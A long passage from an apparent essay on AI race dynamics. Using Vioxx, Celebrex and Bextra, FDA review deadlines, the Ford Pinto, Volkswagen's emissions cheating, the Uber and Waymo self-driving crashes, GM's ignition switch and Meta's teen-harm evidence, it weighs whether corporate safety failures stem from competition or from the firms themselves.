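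The regulator was also weak once a drug was on sale. The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000, but the label carried no warning about them until April 2002, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* At the time, the FDA couldn't order a company to add a warning, so it had to negotiate the wording or take the much more drastic step of starting to remove the drug from the market. When the FDA proposed a label in October 2001 that mentioned the heart risk, Scolnick wrote to colleagues that "we will not accept this label".

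This is strong evidence that the market and the rules encouraged Merck to hide the risk, but weaker evidence that the race with Celebrex did. Without Celebrex, patients who worried about Vioxx could still have gone back to naproxen, and Merck would have had an even larger market to protect. Merck would also still have received the sales while patients suffered the heart attacks.

### How the rivals behaved

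The spread test is whether Merck's competitors did the same things. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the example of a published trial in which patients on Celebrex had fewer ulcers after six months than patients on other painkillers. When the researchers published it, they already had the full 12-month results, which showed no advantage, but left them out. At an FDA hearing in 2005, Pfizer denied that Celebrex caused heart attacks, although it had unpublished evidence to the contrary.

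Pfizer also sold Bextra, a third drug of the same type. Patients who took it after heart surgery had more heart attacks than those on a placebo, according to *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS*. Pfizer withdrew it in 2005. In 2009 a Pfizer subsidiary pleaded guilty to a felony over how it had promoted Bextra, a more serious charge than Merck's.

The pattern goes beyond painkillers. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* examines 15 drugs and one device and concludes that, for ten of the drugs, the FDA had overlooked serious reactions or the manufacturer had hidden them. The researchers chose products that had gone badly wrong, so their figure can't be used to estimate how often drug companies behave well.

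Drugs that block the same enzyme may share a side effect whichever company sells them, so a drug's harms should be judged separately from its maker's conduct. Celebrex also looked dangerous at first. *ADAPT* (Nissen, 2006) recounts that in December 2004 Pfizer announced the end of a trial of Celebrex against colon growths because patients on the drug had significantly more heart problems. But in 2016 PRECISION, a trial of about 24,000 arthritis patients, found moderate doses no worse for the heart than naproxen or ibuprofen. Heart deaths, heart attacks and strokes affected 2.3% of the Celebrex group, 2.5% of the naproxen group and 2.7% of the ibuprofen group. PRECISION doesn't clear Celebrex at high doses, because it tested moderate ones and more than two-thirds of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug early. It does suggest that Pfizer was lucky as well as less culpable, because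 it had defended Celebrex in 2005 without this evidence.

The replacement test gives different answers for different decisions.

| Merck's decision | What a competitor did | Would an ordinarily careful company have done the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch without a heart study | Also declined to study the risk | Probably |
| Tell doctors that naproxen explained VIGOR | Published only the favourable half of a trial | No, it would have given both explanations |
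| Keep the April 2001 death analysis from the FDA | Denied a heart risk despite unpublished evidence | No |
| Withdraw the drug after a placebo trial | Kept Celebrex, withdrew Bextra | Yes |

Two companies with different managers both reported selectively, so the second column supports a structural explanation. The third column supports a firm-level explanation only if the standard of care comes from outside the industry. The FDA set such a standard when it asked Merck, in a warning letter, to give doctors both explanations. Merck also had room to act differently. It survived withdrawing Vioxx and paid the settlements, even though the withdrawal cut its share price almost in half and cost about $700 million in recall expenses alone. Publishing a warning in 2000 would surely have cost less.

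The comparison between Merck and Pfizer has limits, partly because the Vioxx lawsuits opened Merck's files to an extent few other companies have experienced. If Pfizer's staff wrote similar emails about Celebrex, outsiders have seen fewer of them. Some conduct may therefore look peculiar to Merck only because courts made more of its files public.

### Haste without a rival

Deadlines, as well as competition, can hurry a safety decision. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund FDA reviews, and in return the FDA commits to deadlines. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* reports, in its survey of the research, that approvals then began to cluster just before the deadlines.

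Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. The confidence interval was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because withdrawals are rare.

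FDA staff challenged the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter acknowledged mistakes but replied that the FDA's own records also contained errors. With corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, he and his colleagues counted 88 drugs approved near a deadline, with a 15% chance of a severe safety problem, and stood by their conclusion. Downing and colleagues (2017) later found a similar pattern among 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved near a deadline had later safety problems at about 1.9 times the rate of the others.

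Neither study proves that the deadline caused the harm. Reviewers may finish the easy cases early and leave the doubtful ones until last, which would make late approvals riskier even if nobody hurried. If the deadline does matter, the cause is structural but not competitive, because the FDA has no rival that might approve a drug first. A new head of the FDA would probably not help much, because they would face the same deadline.

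Vioxx itself took six months from application to approval, the length of the FDA's faster "priority" review. Even with another year, the reviewers would not have found the heart risk in the file, because Merck's trials hadn't looked for it.

### What approval before sale does to a race

This system became strict after thalidomide, a sedative that a German company began to sell in 1957. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and about 10,000 babies were born with malformed limbs or other defects. In the United States, a 1938 law required companies to show the FDA evidence of safety, but an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more data, and thalidomide never went on sale there, although the American company had sent samples to more than 1,000 doctors.

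The result could easily have been different with a less stubborn reviewer. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove in controlled trials that a drug works and to get the FDA's active approval before selling it.

In the original game between Alder and Birch, a company that skips its tests gains an advantage over one that finishes them. If no company may sell an assistant without passing the tests, skipping them brings no advantage, and neither company has to fear that the other will do it. A careful company then has to trust only the regulator.

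But the companies still compete with each other. Merck and Pfizer couldn't skip trials, so they competed over when to apply, what to test and how to describe the results. Merck chose naproxen for comparison in VIGOR, which left two possible explanations for the heart attacks. The VIGOR researchers also excluded patients taking aspirin, who included many of those most likely to have heart trouble. The Celebrex trial gave a better result at six months than at 12. Companies can also seek a quicker route through the FDA. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* finds that over half of the products approved between 1980 and 2022 used at least one special designation or faster pathway. If AI developers needed approval before release, they would presumably compete in similar ways.

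The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that the 1962 law had greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving their safety, according to *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an article that argues against regulatory delay. His finding on safety is less surprising given that the law's main new requirement was proof that drugs worked. Averages are also a poor way to tell whether a law has prevented a rare disaster like thalidomide.

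### What the 2007 reform added

After Vioxx, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which closed several gaps the case had exposed. The FDA can now order a company to add a safety warning, require further studies after approval, and restrict how a risky drug is distributed. Companies must also register most trials and submit their findings to a public database. With these powers, the FDA could have ordered a trial of Vioxx's effects on the heart in 2000, and wouldn't have had to bargain with Scolnick over the label.

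The evidence on whether the reform has worked is mixed. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked more than 4,200 trials whose results were due in the public database. Companies and universities had reported only 41% on time and 64% at all, and the FDA had not fined anyone for being late. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a 2016 review for emergency physicians, still described the system for reporting side effects as underdeveloped. Its example was the fluoroquinolones, a common group of antibiotics. The FDA had only that year announced stronger warnings about their disabling and possibly permanent side effects.

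Reporting rates don't measure whether companies now hide fewer dangers, which would be more useful to know. Failures on the scale of Vioxx are so rare that it might take decades to detect the effect of even a very effective law. Better monitoring also uncovers more problems, so a rise in warnings after 2007 could mean either that drugs had become more dangerous or that the FDA had become better at noticing problems.

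## What do car safety failures show about companies and competition?

American car makers have never needed the kind of approval that the FDA gives drugs. Each company certifies that its own cars meet federal safety standards, and the government checks later, if at all. If no standard covers a type of crash, a company can launch a car that did badly in its own tests of that crash. Ford did this in 1970 with a small car called the Pinto.

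### A small car in a hurry

By the late 1960s the Volkswagen Beetle and small Japanese cars were selling well in America, and Ford's managers spent two years arguing over whether to compete. *Pinto Madness* (1977), the Mother Jones article that made the Ford Pinto infamous, describes the argument. Ford's president, Semon Knudsen, was content to leave small cars to the importers because Ford made good money on bigger ones. Lee Iacocca, a rising executive, said the importers would capture the whole market if Ford stayed out. Iacocca won, and Knudsen later left the company.

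Iacocca wanted the Pinto to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds, cost no more than $2,000 and reach showrooms as a 1971 model. A new car usually took about 43 months from conception to production, but Ford allowed just under 25 for the Pinto. Making the machines that stamp and shape the parts took about 18 months and could not be sped up, so Ford had to start around month seven, while engineers were still designing the car. That work was well under way by the time crash tests showed that the fuel tank was weak.

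The Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash and a row of exposed bolts in front of it. In Ford's tests at 21 miles per hour, the impact pushed the tank forward and punctured it. In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a larger Ford hit it from behind at roughly 30 miles per hour. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, lost parts of his fingers and one ear.

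A jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in *punitive damages*, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the wrongdoer, and the trial judge cut this to $3.5 million. The appeal judge Tamura (1981), in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, upheld the reduced award and called Ford's attitude "callous indifference to public safety". According to his opinion, a stronger rear frame, a smooth axle housing, a better bumper and more crush space would have cost $15.30 a car in total and kept the tank safe in a crash like Gray's. A shield between the tank and the bolts would have cost $2.35.

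Appeal judges have to read the evidence in the winner's favour, so the opinion shows what a jury could reasonably believe about Ford, not necessarily what a neutral historian would conclude.

### Was the Pinto worse than its rivals?

The Ford memo behind much of the popular Pinto story can't have guided the car's design, because Ford's staff wrote it in 1973, almost three years after the launch. They put the cost of an $11 repair to 12.5 million vehicles at $137 million and the value of preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and some burned-out cars at $49.5 million, and concluded that the repair wasn't worth making. They valued each life at $200,000, the government's own figure. The memo was about fires after rollovers and covered every maker's cars and light trucks. Ford sent it to the regulator to argue against a proposed standard.

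Tamura relied on better evidence, a report that Ford managers discussed at a product meeting in April 1971. It covered the likely cost of a proposed federal standard on fuel leaks and the money Ford would save by putting off even minimal repairs. By his account, Ford waited because of cost rather than a rival's launch date.

Pinto fires also killed far fewer people than the popular story suggests. Mother Jones estimated that they had killed at least 500 people who would otherwise have escaped serious injury. Federal investigators found 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires between 1970 and mid-1977, and didn't establish how many of those people would have survived the crash without the fire.

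The law professor Gary Schwartz compared the Pinto with its competitors in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), and *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a business ethics paper, goes through his figures. Each year there were 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire for every million Pintos on the road, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general and 6.8 for all vehicles. The Pinto did as well as General Motors' Vega and better than the Volkswagen, though worse than the Toyota. Its overall death rate was 8.7% below the average for its class in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976.

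The Pinto's record was worse in rear-end fires, the kind of accident at issue. From 1975 to 1980 its death rate in these fires was about 22% higher than that of other small cars (2.74 against 2.24). Schwartz warned against relying on this comparison. The other cars include the Beetle, which has its engine at the back and its fuel tank elsewhere, and this makes them look better as a group, while Ford had improved the later Pintos, which makes the Pinto look better.

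Ford's rivals designed their small cars in much the same way. Most American small cars of the time had the fuel tank behind the rear axle. At Ford's 1980 trial in Indiana for reckless homicide, an expert witness against the company conceded that the Pinto's flimsy bumper was about the same as those on the Vega, the Gremlin and the Dodge Colt, and added, "I would say they were all bad." Ford also showed films of several other small cars suffering similar damage when a van hit them from behind. The jury acquitted the company.

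The sociologists Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, go furthest in blaming the setting. They argue that nobody at Ford decided to sell an unsafe car, and that the tank resulted from separate departments doing their routine work within a wider network of rivals, regulators and accepted engineering practice. They think the usual story wrongly concentrates on the decision-makers in a single company.

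Malcolm Gladwell defended the engineers' way of thinking in a 2015 *New Yorker* essay. *A Tipping Point* (2016), by the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, objected that the essay treated the public's wish for reasonably safe cars as unrealistic.

Much of the case against Ford still holds after the corrections. Schwartz himself supported holding Ford liable, though he found the punitive damages hard to justify. Senior managers had seen the crash tests, and Ford put off cheap repairs. The Vega, which went on sale a day before the Pinto and competed with the same imports, passed rear-end tests that the Pinto failed, so competition didn't make a leaking tank inevitable.

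The evidence doesn't support the idea that Ford was uniquely murderous. The race with imported cars plausibly explains why Ford developed the Pinto in 25 months, but it explains less of what Ford did afterwards. Ford had years to change its production machinery, but it altered new Pintos to pass a rear-impact test only for the 1977 model year, when a federal standard required it. It agreed to repair the older cars only in 1978, when the government was about to order a recall. Price competition may have contributed to the delay. One Ford engineer told Mother Jones that an extra $25 in production costs could price a small car out of the market. By that standard, a $15.30 fix would seem a substantial expense, but it is hard to say the same of a $2.35 one.

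### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

In 2013 a non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads, using portable instruments. The council expected to show Europeans how clean diesels could be under strict American limits. A Volkswagen Jetta gave off 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs and help to form smog. A Volkswagen Passat gave off 5 to 20 times the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when tested in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

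California's regulators and the US Environmental Protection Agency questioned Volkswagen about its cars' emissions for over a year. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for an update that didn't solve the problem. In September 2015 it admitted that its software could recognise a laboratory test from clues such as a steering wheel that never turned, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including more than half a million in the United States.

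Other makers' diesels also polluted heavily on the road. In 2016 the British government tested 37 popular diesels, and none met the laboratory emissions limit in real driving. The newer ones emitted about six times the limit on average. The testers found no other company using software like Volkswagen's. But many cars reduced their pollution controls in cool weather, and their makers relied on a European rule that allowed this where necessary to protect the engine.

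A weak test explains this shared failure well. The laboratory cycle was gentle and predictable, and companies gained nothing by making cars cleaner than it required, because drivers can't see nitrogen oxides. European makers could also choose which national authority approved a car, and they paid for the tests. Drivers in the inspection study by Bennett and colleagues could similarly look for a lenient garage. Replacing Volkswagen's management would not have made the other companies' cars cleaner.

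Volkswagen's deception needs a different explanation. When it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, the company admitted that its engineers had realised in 2006 that they couldn't build a diesel that met the new American emissions limit and would also sell. They wrote software to cheat the emissions tests instead, and supervisors knew. Volkswagen also admitted that employees deleted thousands of files years later, as the company prepared to confess. It paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties in that settlement alone.

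Competition was part of the motive because Volkswagen was trying to win American buyers with clean diesels. But nothing in the market required it to sell that engine in America. It could have sold a more expensive or less fuel-efficient car, or stayed out of the American diesel market. Volkswagen wasn't the only company to deceive regulators, though. Fiat Chrysler's American arm pleaded guilty in 2022 to a conspiracy involving about 100,000 diesel vehicles. Because the two companies had separate managements, the deception looks less peculiar to Volkswagen, but two cases don't show that it was common across the industry.

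In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an illegal agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting it. The companies already had the technology to clean exhaust gases better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete on doing so. Part of the trouble with diesels came from too little competition. BMW's part in the agreement also makes it a less clear example of a careful company than the road tests suggest.

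### Uber and Waymo in the same race

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash to illustrate competitive pressure, but did not show that another company would have behaved as Uber did. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, published findings in 2019 that allow a better comparison.

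The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second because Uber wanted to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving. In simulations of the crash, Volvo's system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs.

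A human operator was supposed to step in, but she was looking at her phone. Months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had no safety division and no safety plan for the programme, and its managers rarely checked the video of operators.

The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors, however, declined to charge Uber, while the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

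Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, was racing to build the same product as Uber and testing in the same state. In 2013 Google filmed employees using a partly automated car and saw them napping, putting on make-up and playing with their phones at up to 56 miles per hour. Because of this, it stopped developing systems that relied on a person to take over. Waymo's chief executive described the episode to reporters in the autumn of 2017, so the danger was public knowledge at about the time Uber was removing its second operator.

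The two companies were also at very different stages. According to internal documents obtained by the *New York Times*, Uber was struggling in March 2018 to reach its target of 13 miles between human interventions. Waymo had reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles in California the year before. The companies drove on different roads and counted interventions differently, so the ratio means little, but Uber was certainly behind.

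Uber was also under more pressure than Waymo. Its previous chief executive had called self-driving cars "existential" for the business, since a rival with no drivers to pay could undercut its fares. Waymo had a rich parent company and no taxi business to lose. This fits the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which teams that know they are behind take more risks. Competitive pressure can therefore explain some of the gap between the two companies, but not Uber's lack of a safety plan, since writing one would have taken very little time.

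Oversight was weak for every company. There was no federal standard for automated driving, and companies could choose whether to describe their safety practices to the government. States competed to attract the tests. In December 2016, California cancelled the registration of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit, although about 20 other companies had applied. Uber then trucked the cars to Arizona, where the governor publicly welcomed them. Arizona's lax oversight applied to every company testing in the state, but Uber had moved its cars there to avoid California's permit requirement.

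A peer-reviewed 2025 study by Waymo's own researchers covered 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel, up to January of that year. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths, though serious crashes are rare enough that the second figure is uncertain. The results describe the finished service, not Waymo's testing in 2018, so they can't prove that its cars would have stopped for Herzberg. But they show that a company could be more careful than Uber and still lead the race. Uber gave its self-driving unit to Aurora in 2020 in exchange for a stake in that company.

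Even Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, did considerably worse. In October 2023 one of its driverless cars hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to federal regulators. California suspended its permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024. Two of the three competitors failed badly, which is more than one would expect if Uber's character were the whole explanation.

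### The ignition switch, a failure without a race

General Motors sold millions of small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine while the car was moving, which also disabled the airbags. Engineers knew about the stalling for about a decade before the first recall, in February 2014. The company paid compensation for 124 deaths and forfeited $900 million to the US government.

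The lawyer General Motors hired to investigate found that staff had classified the stalling as an inconvenience to customers rather than a safety problem, so they never treated it as urgent. In 2006 an engineer quietly approved a better switch, which reportedly cost less than a dollar more, without changing the part number. Investigators who later tried to understand why newer cars behaved differently from older ones believed the switches were identical. Committees met for years, and managers agreed on steps that none of them took.

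General Motors was not working to a deadline set by a rival's launch, and its delay was far too long for haste to explain. It did face competition in a broader sense, and it was cutting costs on its way to bankruptcy in 2009. But there was hardly any race, and the case still involved a known danger, a cheap repair and years of silence, as the Pinto case did. Those features alone therefore can't be evidence of racing, and investigators who find them in a company that was racing still have to show that the race mattered.

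The regulator also missed the pattern, and its staff decided in 2007 not to investigate the airbag failures. Once the scandal broke, recalls rose across the industry. Fortune's *A radical look at auto safety* (2015) reports that companies recalled more than 60 million vehicles in America in 2014, double the previous record, and that General Motors spent $4.1 billion recalling nearly 27 million of them. Toyota and Honda also had serious defects. So many recalls in one year suggest that several carmakers had been slow to recall vehicles and moved faster once delay became expensive. Honda's exploding airbags came from an outside supplier, though, so part of the rise had a separate cause.

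### Standards for everyone, then recalls one at a time

Before 1966, American car makers decided for themselves how safe to make their cars. *1978*, a textbook chapter on the Pinto recall, notes that no model had safety door locks until 1955, although doors had been coming open in 42% of serious crashes. Comparing the makers would not have revealed this problem, because none of them had the locks. In 1956 Ford advertised seat belts and padded dashboards, and Chevrolet outsold it. The industry took this as proof that safety doesn't sell, but the evidence was weak because Chevrolet had also outsold Ford the year before.

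The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 let the government set minimum standards for every new car, including imports. Once the standards required seat belts, a company that fitted them could no longer lose sales to a rival that sold cheaper cars without them. Deaths per 100 million miles driven have fallen from about 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.2 in 2024. Better roads, better medicine and less drunk driving account for some of that fall, and the rate had already been falling for decades before the law.

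A standard protects people only from the dangers it covers. The first federal rule on fuel leaks, in 1967, dealt only with frontal crashes. In January 1969 the regulator proposed adding a rear-impact test at 20 miles per hour with a moving barrier, and Ford publicly supported it. In August 1970, the month Pinto production began, the regulator proposed a harder test with a fixed barrier. Ford and other carmakers objected, and the rear-impact rule did not apply to new cars until the 1977 models. The regulator estimated in 1983 that the rule had reduced the fatality rate by 27%, though *Polishing up the Pinto* points out that this is 27% of a fairly small number.

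*The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, describes how the regulator then largely gave up on writing standards and turned to recalls. Courts struck down or delayed several of its standards because the supporting tests weren't good enough. Congress, facing angry drivers, cancelled a rule that stopped cars from starting until people fastened their seat belts. Recalls were much easier, because courts rarely overruled the regulator when it declared a particular car defective. Mashaw and Harfst strongly criticized the change and doubted that recalls had done much for safety.

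Safety standards and recalls correspond quite closely to the accounts that blame competition and individual companies, respectively. A standard applies to every carmaker before the sale and can remove the reward for cutting corners. A recall applies to one carmaker afterwards and affects the others mainly by frightening them. The Pinto recall singled out Ford, although most small cars of the time would probably have failed the same test. The regulator's engineers hit Pintos with a large car at 35 miles per hour, with its nose weighted down and its headlights on to provide a spark, instead of using the normal barrier. When an interviewer later asked one of the engineers why only Ford had to recall its cars, he compared Ford to a shoplifter who complains that his friends weren't caught.

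His answer is fair about blame, because other makers' bad tanks didn't improve Ford's, but it left many people unprotected. Owners of 1.5 million Pintos and nearly identical Mercury Bobcats could get a plastic shield and a better filler pipe, while people in comparable cars from other makers got nothing until they bought a newer model.

Recalls also depend on somebody noticing the defect. Crashes involving Firestone tyres that came apart, mostly on Ford Explorers, killed 238 people in the United States. The tyres had met the federal standard, and Ford and Firestone publicly blamed each other. In 2000 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to send the regulator early reports of deaths, injuries and warranty claims. General Motors was subject to that law throughout the years when its staff classified the ignition switch defect as a customer convenience issue.

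## What do social media harms show about companies and competition?

Social media companies deny that their products do much harm, whereas nobody doubted that the fires in Ford Pintos burned people. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), American parents and school districts had about 2,000 lawsuits pending in March 2026. They accuse companies such as Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, of hooking children on designs that damaged their mental health. Dividing responsibility for that damage between the companies and their competition for users' time makes sense only if the damage is real.

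### How much harm is there to explain?

Depression among American teenagers rose sharply in the 2010s, as smartphones spread. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames phones and social media for much of the rise. Critics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers reply that most studies find weak links or none, and that teenagers may turn to social media because they are already unhappy.

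In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for very little of the variation in their well-being, at most 0.4%. However, their measure combined social media with television and games.

Experiments give better evidence of cause. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US elections, and their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared American colleges that got Facebook early with colleges that got it later, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by a similar amount. Both studies cover adults, and the second covers a period before Facebook had an endless video feed.

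A small average effect can include serious harm to a few people. If 5% of users got worse by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.05 standard deviations. A juror can therefore believe both that the average effect is small and that a particular girl was badly hurt. But nobody can tell from the average whether she was one of the people harmed, just as nobody could tell from the Vioxx trials whose heart attacks the drug had caused.

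In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research didn't show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population. The same year, the US Surgeon General warned that nobody could yet call it safe enough for children. The argument about blame therefore depends on a harm whose size is uncertain.

### How apps compete for attention

Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube are free for most users and earn most of their money from advertising, and people who stay longer see more ads. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in August 2026 that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of their well-being, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026).

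Users also tend to go where their friends are, so an app becomes less useful to a teenager when some of her friends leave it. Her free time is limited, so an app that holds her attention longer takes some of that time from other apps.

Suppose two apps each get 60 minutes of a teenager's day, and either can add autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. If only one adds it, that app gains 30 minutes, 20 from its rival and 10 from the teenager's sleep. If both add it, the 20-minute gains from each other cancel out, so each app gets 70 minutes and the teenager loses 20 minutes of sleep.

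Both companies now earn more than before, unlike Alder and Birch in their race. A single owner of both apps would still add autoplay, because 140 minutes of advertising is worth more than 120, whereas a single owner of Alder and Birch would never have hurried either company.

Competition matters more if autoplay also has a drawback for companies, such as angry parents. Suppose the drawback is as bad for each company as losing 15 minutes of viewing. A single owner of both apps would leave autoplay out, because it adds only 10 minutes per app. Two rivals would both add it, because each gains 30 minutes by doing so whatever the other does, and both would end up with the equivalent of 55 minutes. If the drawback were equivalent to losing less than 10 minutes, the advertising business would explain autoplay without any race. If it were equivalent to losing more than 30, the race couldn't explain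 autoplay either, and the reason would have to be something about the company.

### TikTok and the launch of Reels

TikTok, a short-video app from the Chinese company ByteDance, changed what its rivals offered. Facebook and Instagram had built their feeds mainly around people the user knew or followed. TikTok shows full-screen videos one after another, and its software picks each one by predicting what will keep that user watching, so newcomers don't need friends on the app. The app grew quickly after ByteDance merged it with the lip-syncing app Musical.ly in 2018.

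Instagram launched Reels, its own feed of short videos, in more than 50 countries in August 2020. YouTube began testing Shorts in India the next month, and Snapchat added Spotlight in November. In February 2022 Meta reported that Facebook had lost daily users for the first time, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors how fast TikTok was growing. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in a day. The company kept promoting Reels even though it then earned less from advertising than the older feeds, which is good evidence that Meta feared losing users' time to a rival.

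Competition from TikTok can't explain everything that critics dislike about Instagram. Before TikTok was a serious threat in America, Instagram already had like counts and endless scrolling, and had stopped showing posts in chronological order. But Snapchat was already a rival, and Instagram had copied its disappearing "Stories" in 2016, so competition may still have shaped some of the earlier designs.

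### Users who want to leave together

Customers normally punish a bad product by leaving. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested how well this works for social media. In 2023 they asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Real money was at stake, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

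The researchers first asked each student how much they would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stayed. They then asked the same question on the assumption that all the other participants at the university had been offered money to leave too. Finally, they asked whether the student would pay, or need to be paid, for *all* the participants to leave, including the student. These are the average answers of people who used each app:

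| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | needs $55 | needs $47 |
| The student, when others have also had an offer to leave | needs $39 | needs $37 |
| Everyone taking part, including the student | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The average user would have quit alone only if paid, but would have paid for everyone to quit together. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for that. The researchers call this a *product market trap*, because people use a product they would prefer not to exist. When they repeated the study with map apps, the average student wanted the apps to exist, so a general dislike of technology probably doesn't explain the result.

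The students were not a random sample, since only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one chose to take part in the study of leaving. The estimated size of the trap also depends on the question users are asked. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report that only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, far fewer than the 60% who would have paid for their campus to leave it. Among Instagram users, 57% said they would prefer a world without Instagram. Among users who wished the app didn't exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, and 76% of those on Instagram cited it.

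The trap catches users rather than companies. It supports a structural account because it weakens the usual penalty for a harmful product, but it doesn't require a race, since Bursztyn and colleagues point out that it can arise with a single platform. Any owner can gain by making life worse for people who don't use its platform, for instance by hiding comments from anyone without an account, as TikTok does. In their 2026 brief, they doubt that splitting the market among more platforms would necessarily help.

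### What Meta's staff found and what its managers did

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to US regulators and *The Wall Street Journal*. She told a Senate committee that the company's leaders knew how to make Facebook and Instagram safer but put profits first.

The best-known document is a 2019 slide stating that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such issues, that some of the research involved as few as 40 teenagers, and that for 11 of 12 problems, more of the girls who struggled with them said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Those are fair objections to the headline, but they don't explain why the public first heard about the research from a leak. Six months before the leak, Zuckerberg had told Congress that the research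 he had seen showed social apps could benefit mental health. Merck had similarly given doctors only the favourable explanation of its Vioxx trial.

Other documents in Haugen's collection concern a 2018 change that made Facebook favour posts likely to attract comments and shares. Staff found that it also favoured angry and false posts. In 2020 they proposed removing a boost for posts that the software predicted long chains of people would share. Facebook removed it for posts about politics and health, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg didn't want to go further if it would materially reduce users' interactions. He later said that promoting anger for profit would make no sense, because advertisers don't want their ads beside angry posts.

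Lawsuits have produced more evidence about proposals that managers rejected. Massachusetts alleges that in 2020 Zuckerberg overruled staff who wanted to ban filters imitating cosmetic surgery, and said that users wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. Meta answered that it already banned filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery.

According to a brief that school districts filed in 2025, Meta's researchers recommended in 2019 that every teenager's Instagram account be private by default, to protect them from strangers. The company's growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million teenage users a year as a result. Meta did not make all teenagers' accounts private by default until 2024. Estimates like this can show whether a company could have chosen differently. Instagram had more than a billion users in 2019, so the loss looks bearable, although teenagers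 probably matter more to an app's future than other users do.

The same brief describes Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the result, and says the study's method was flawed. Allcott and his colleagues had already published a similar finding, but after Project Mercury, Meta's managers could no longer claim to be unaware of the evidence.

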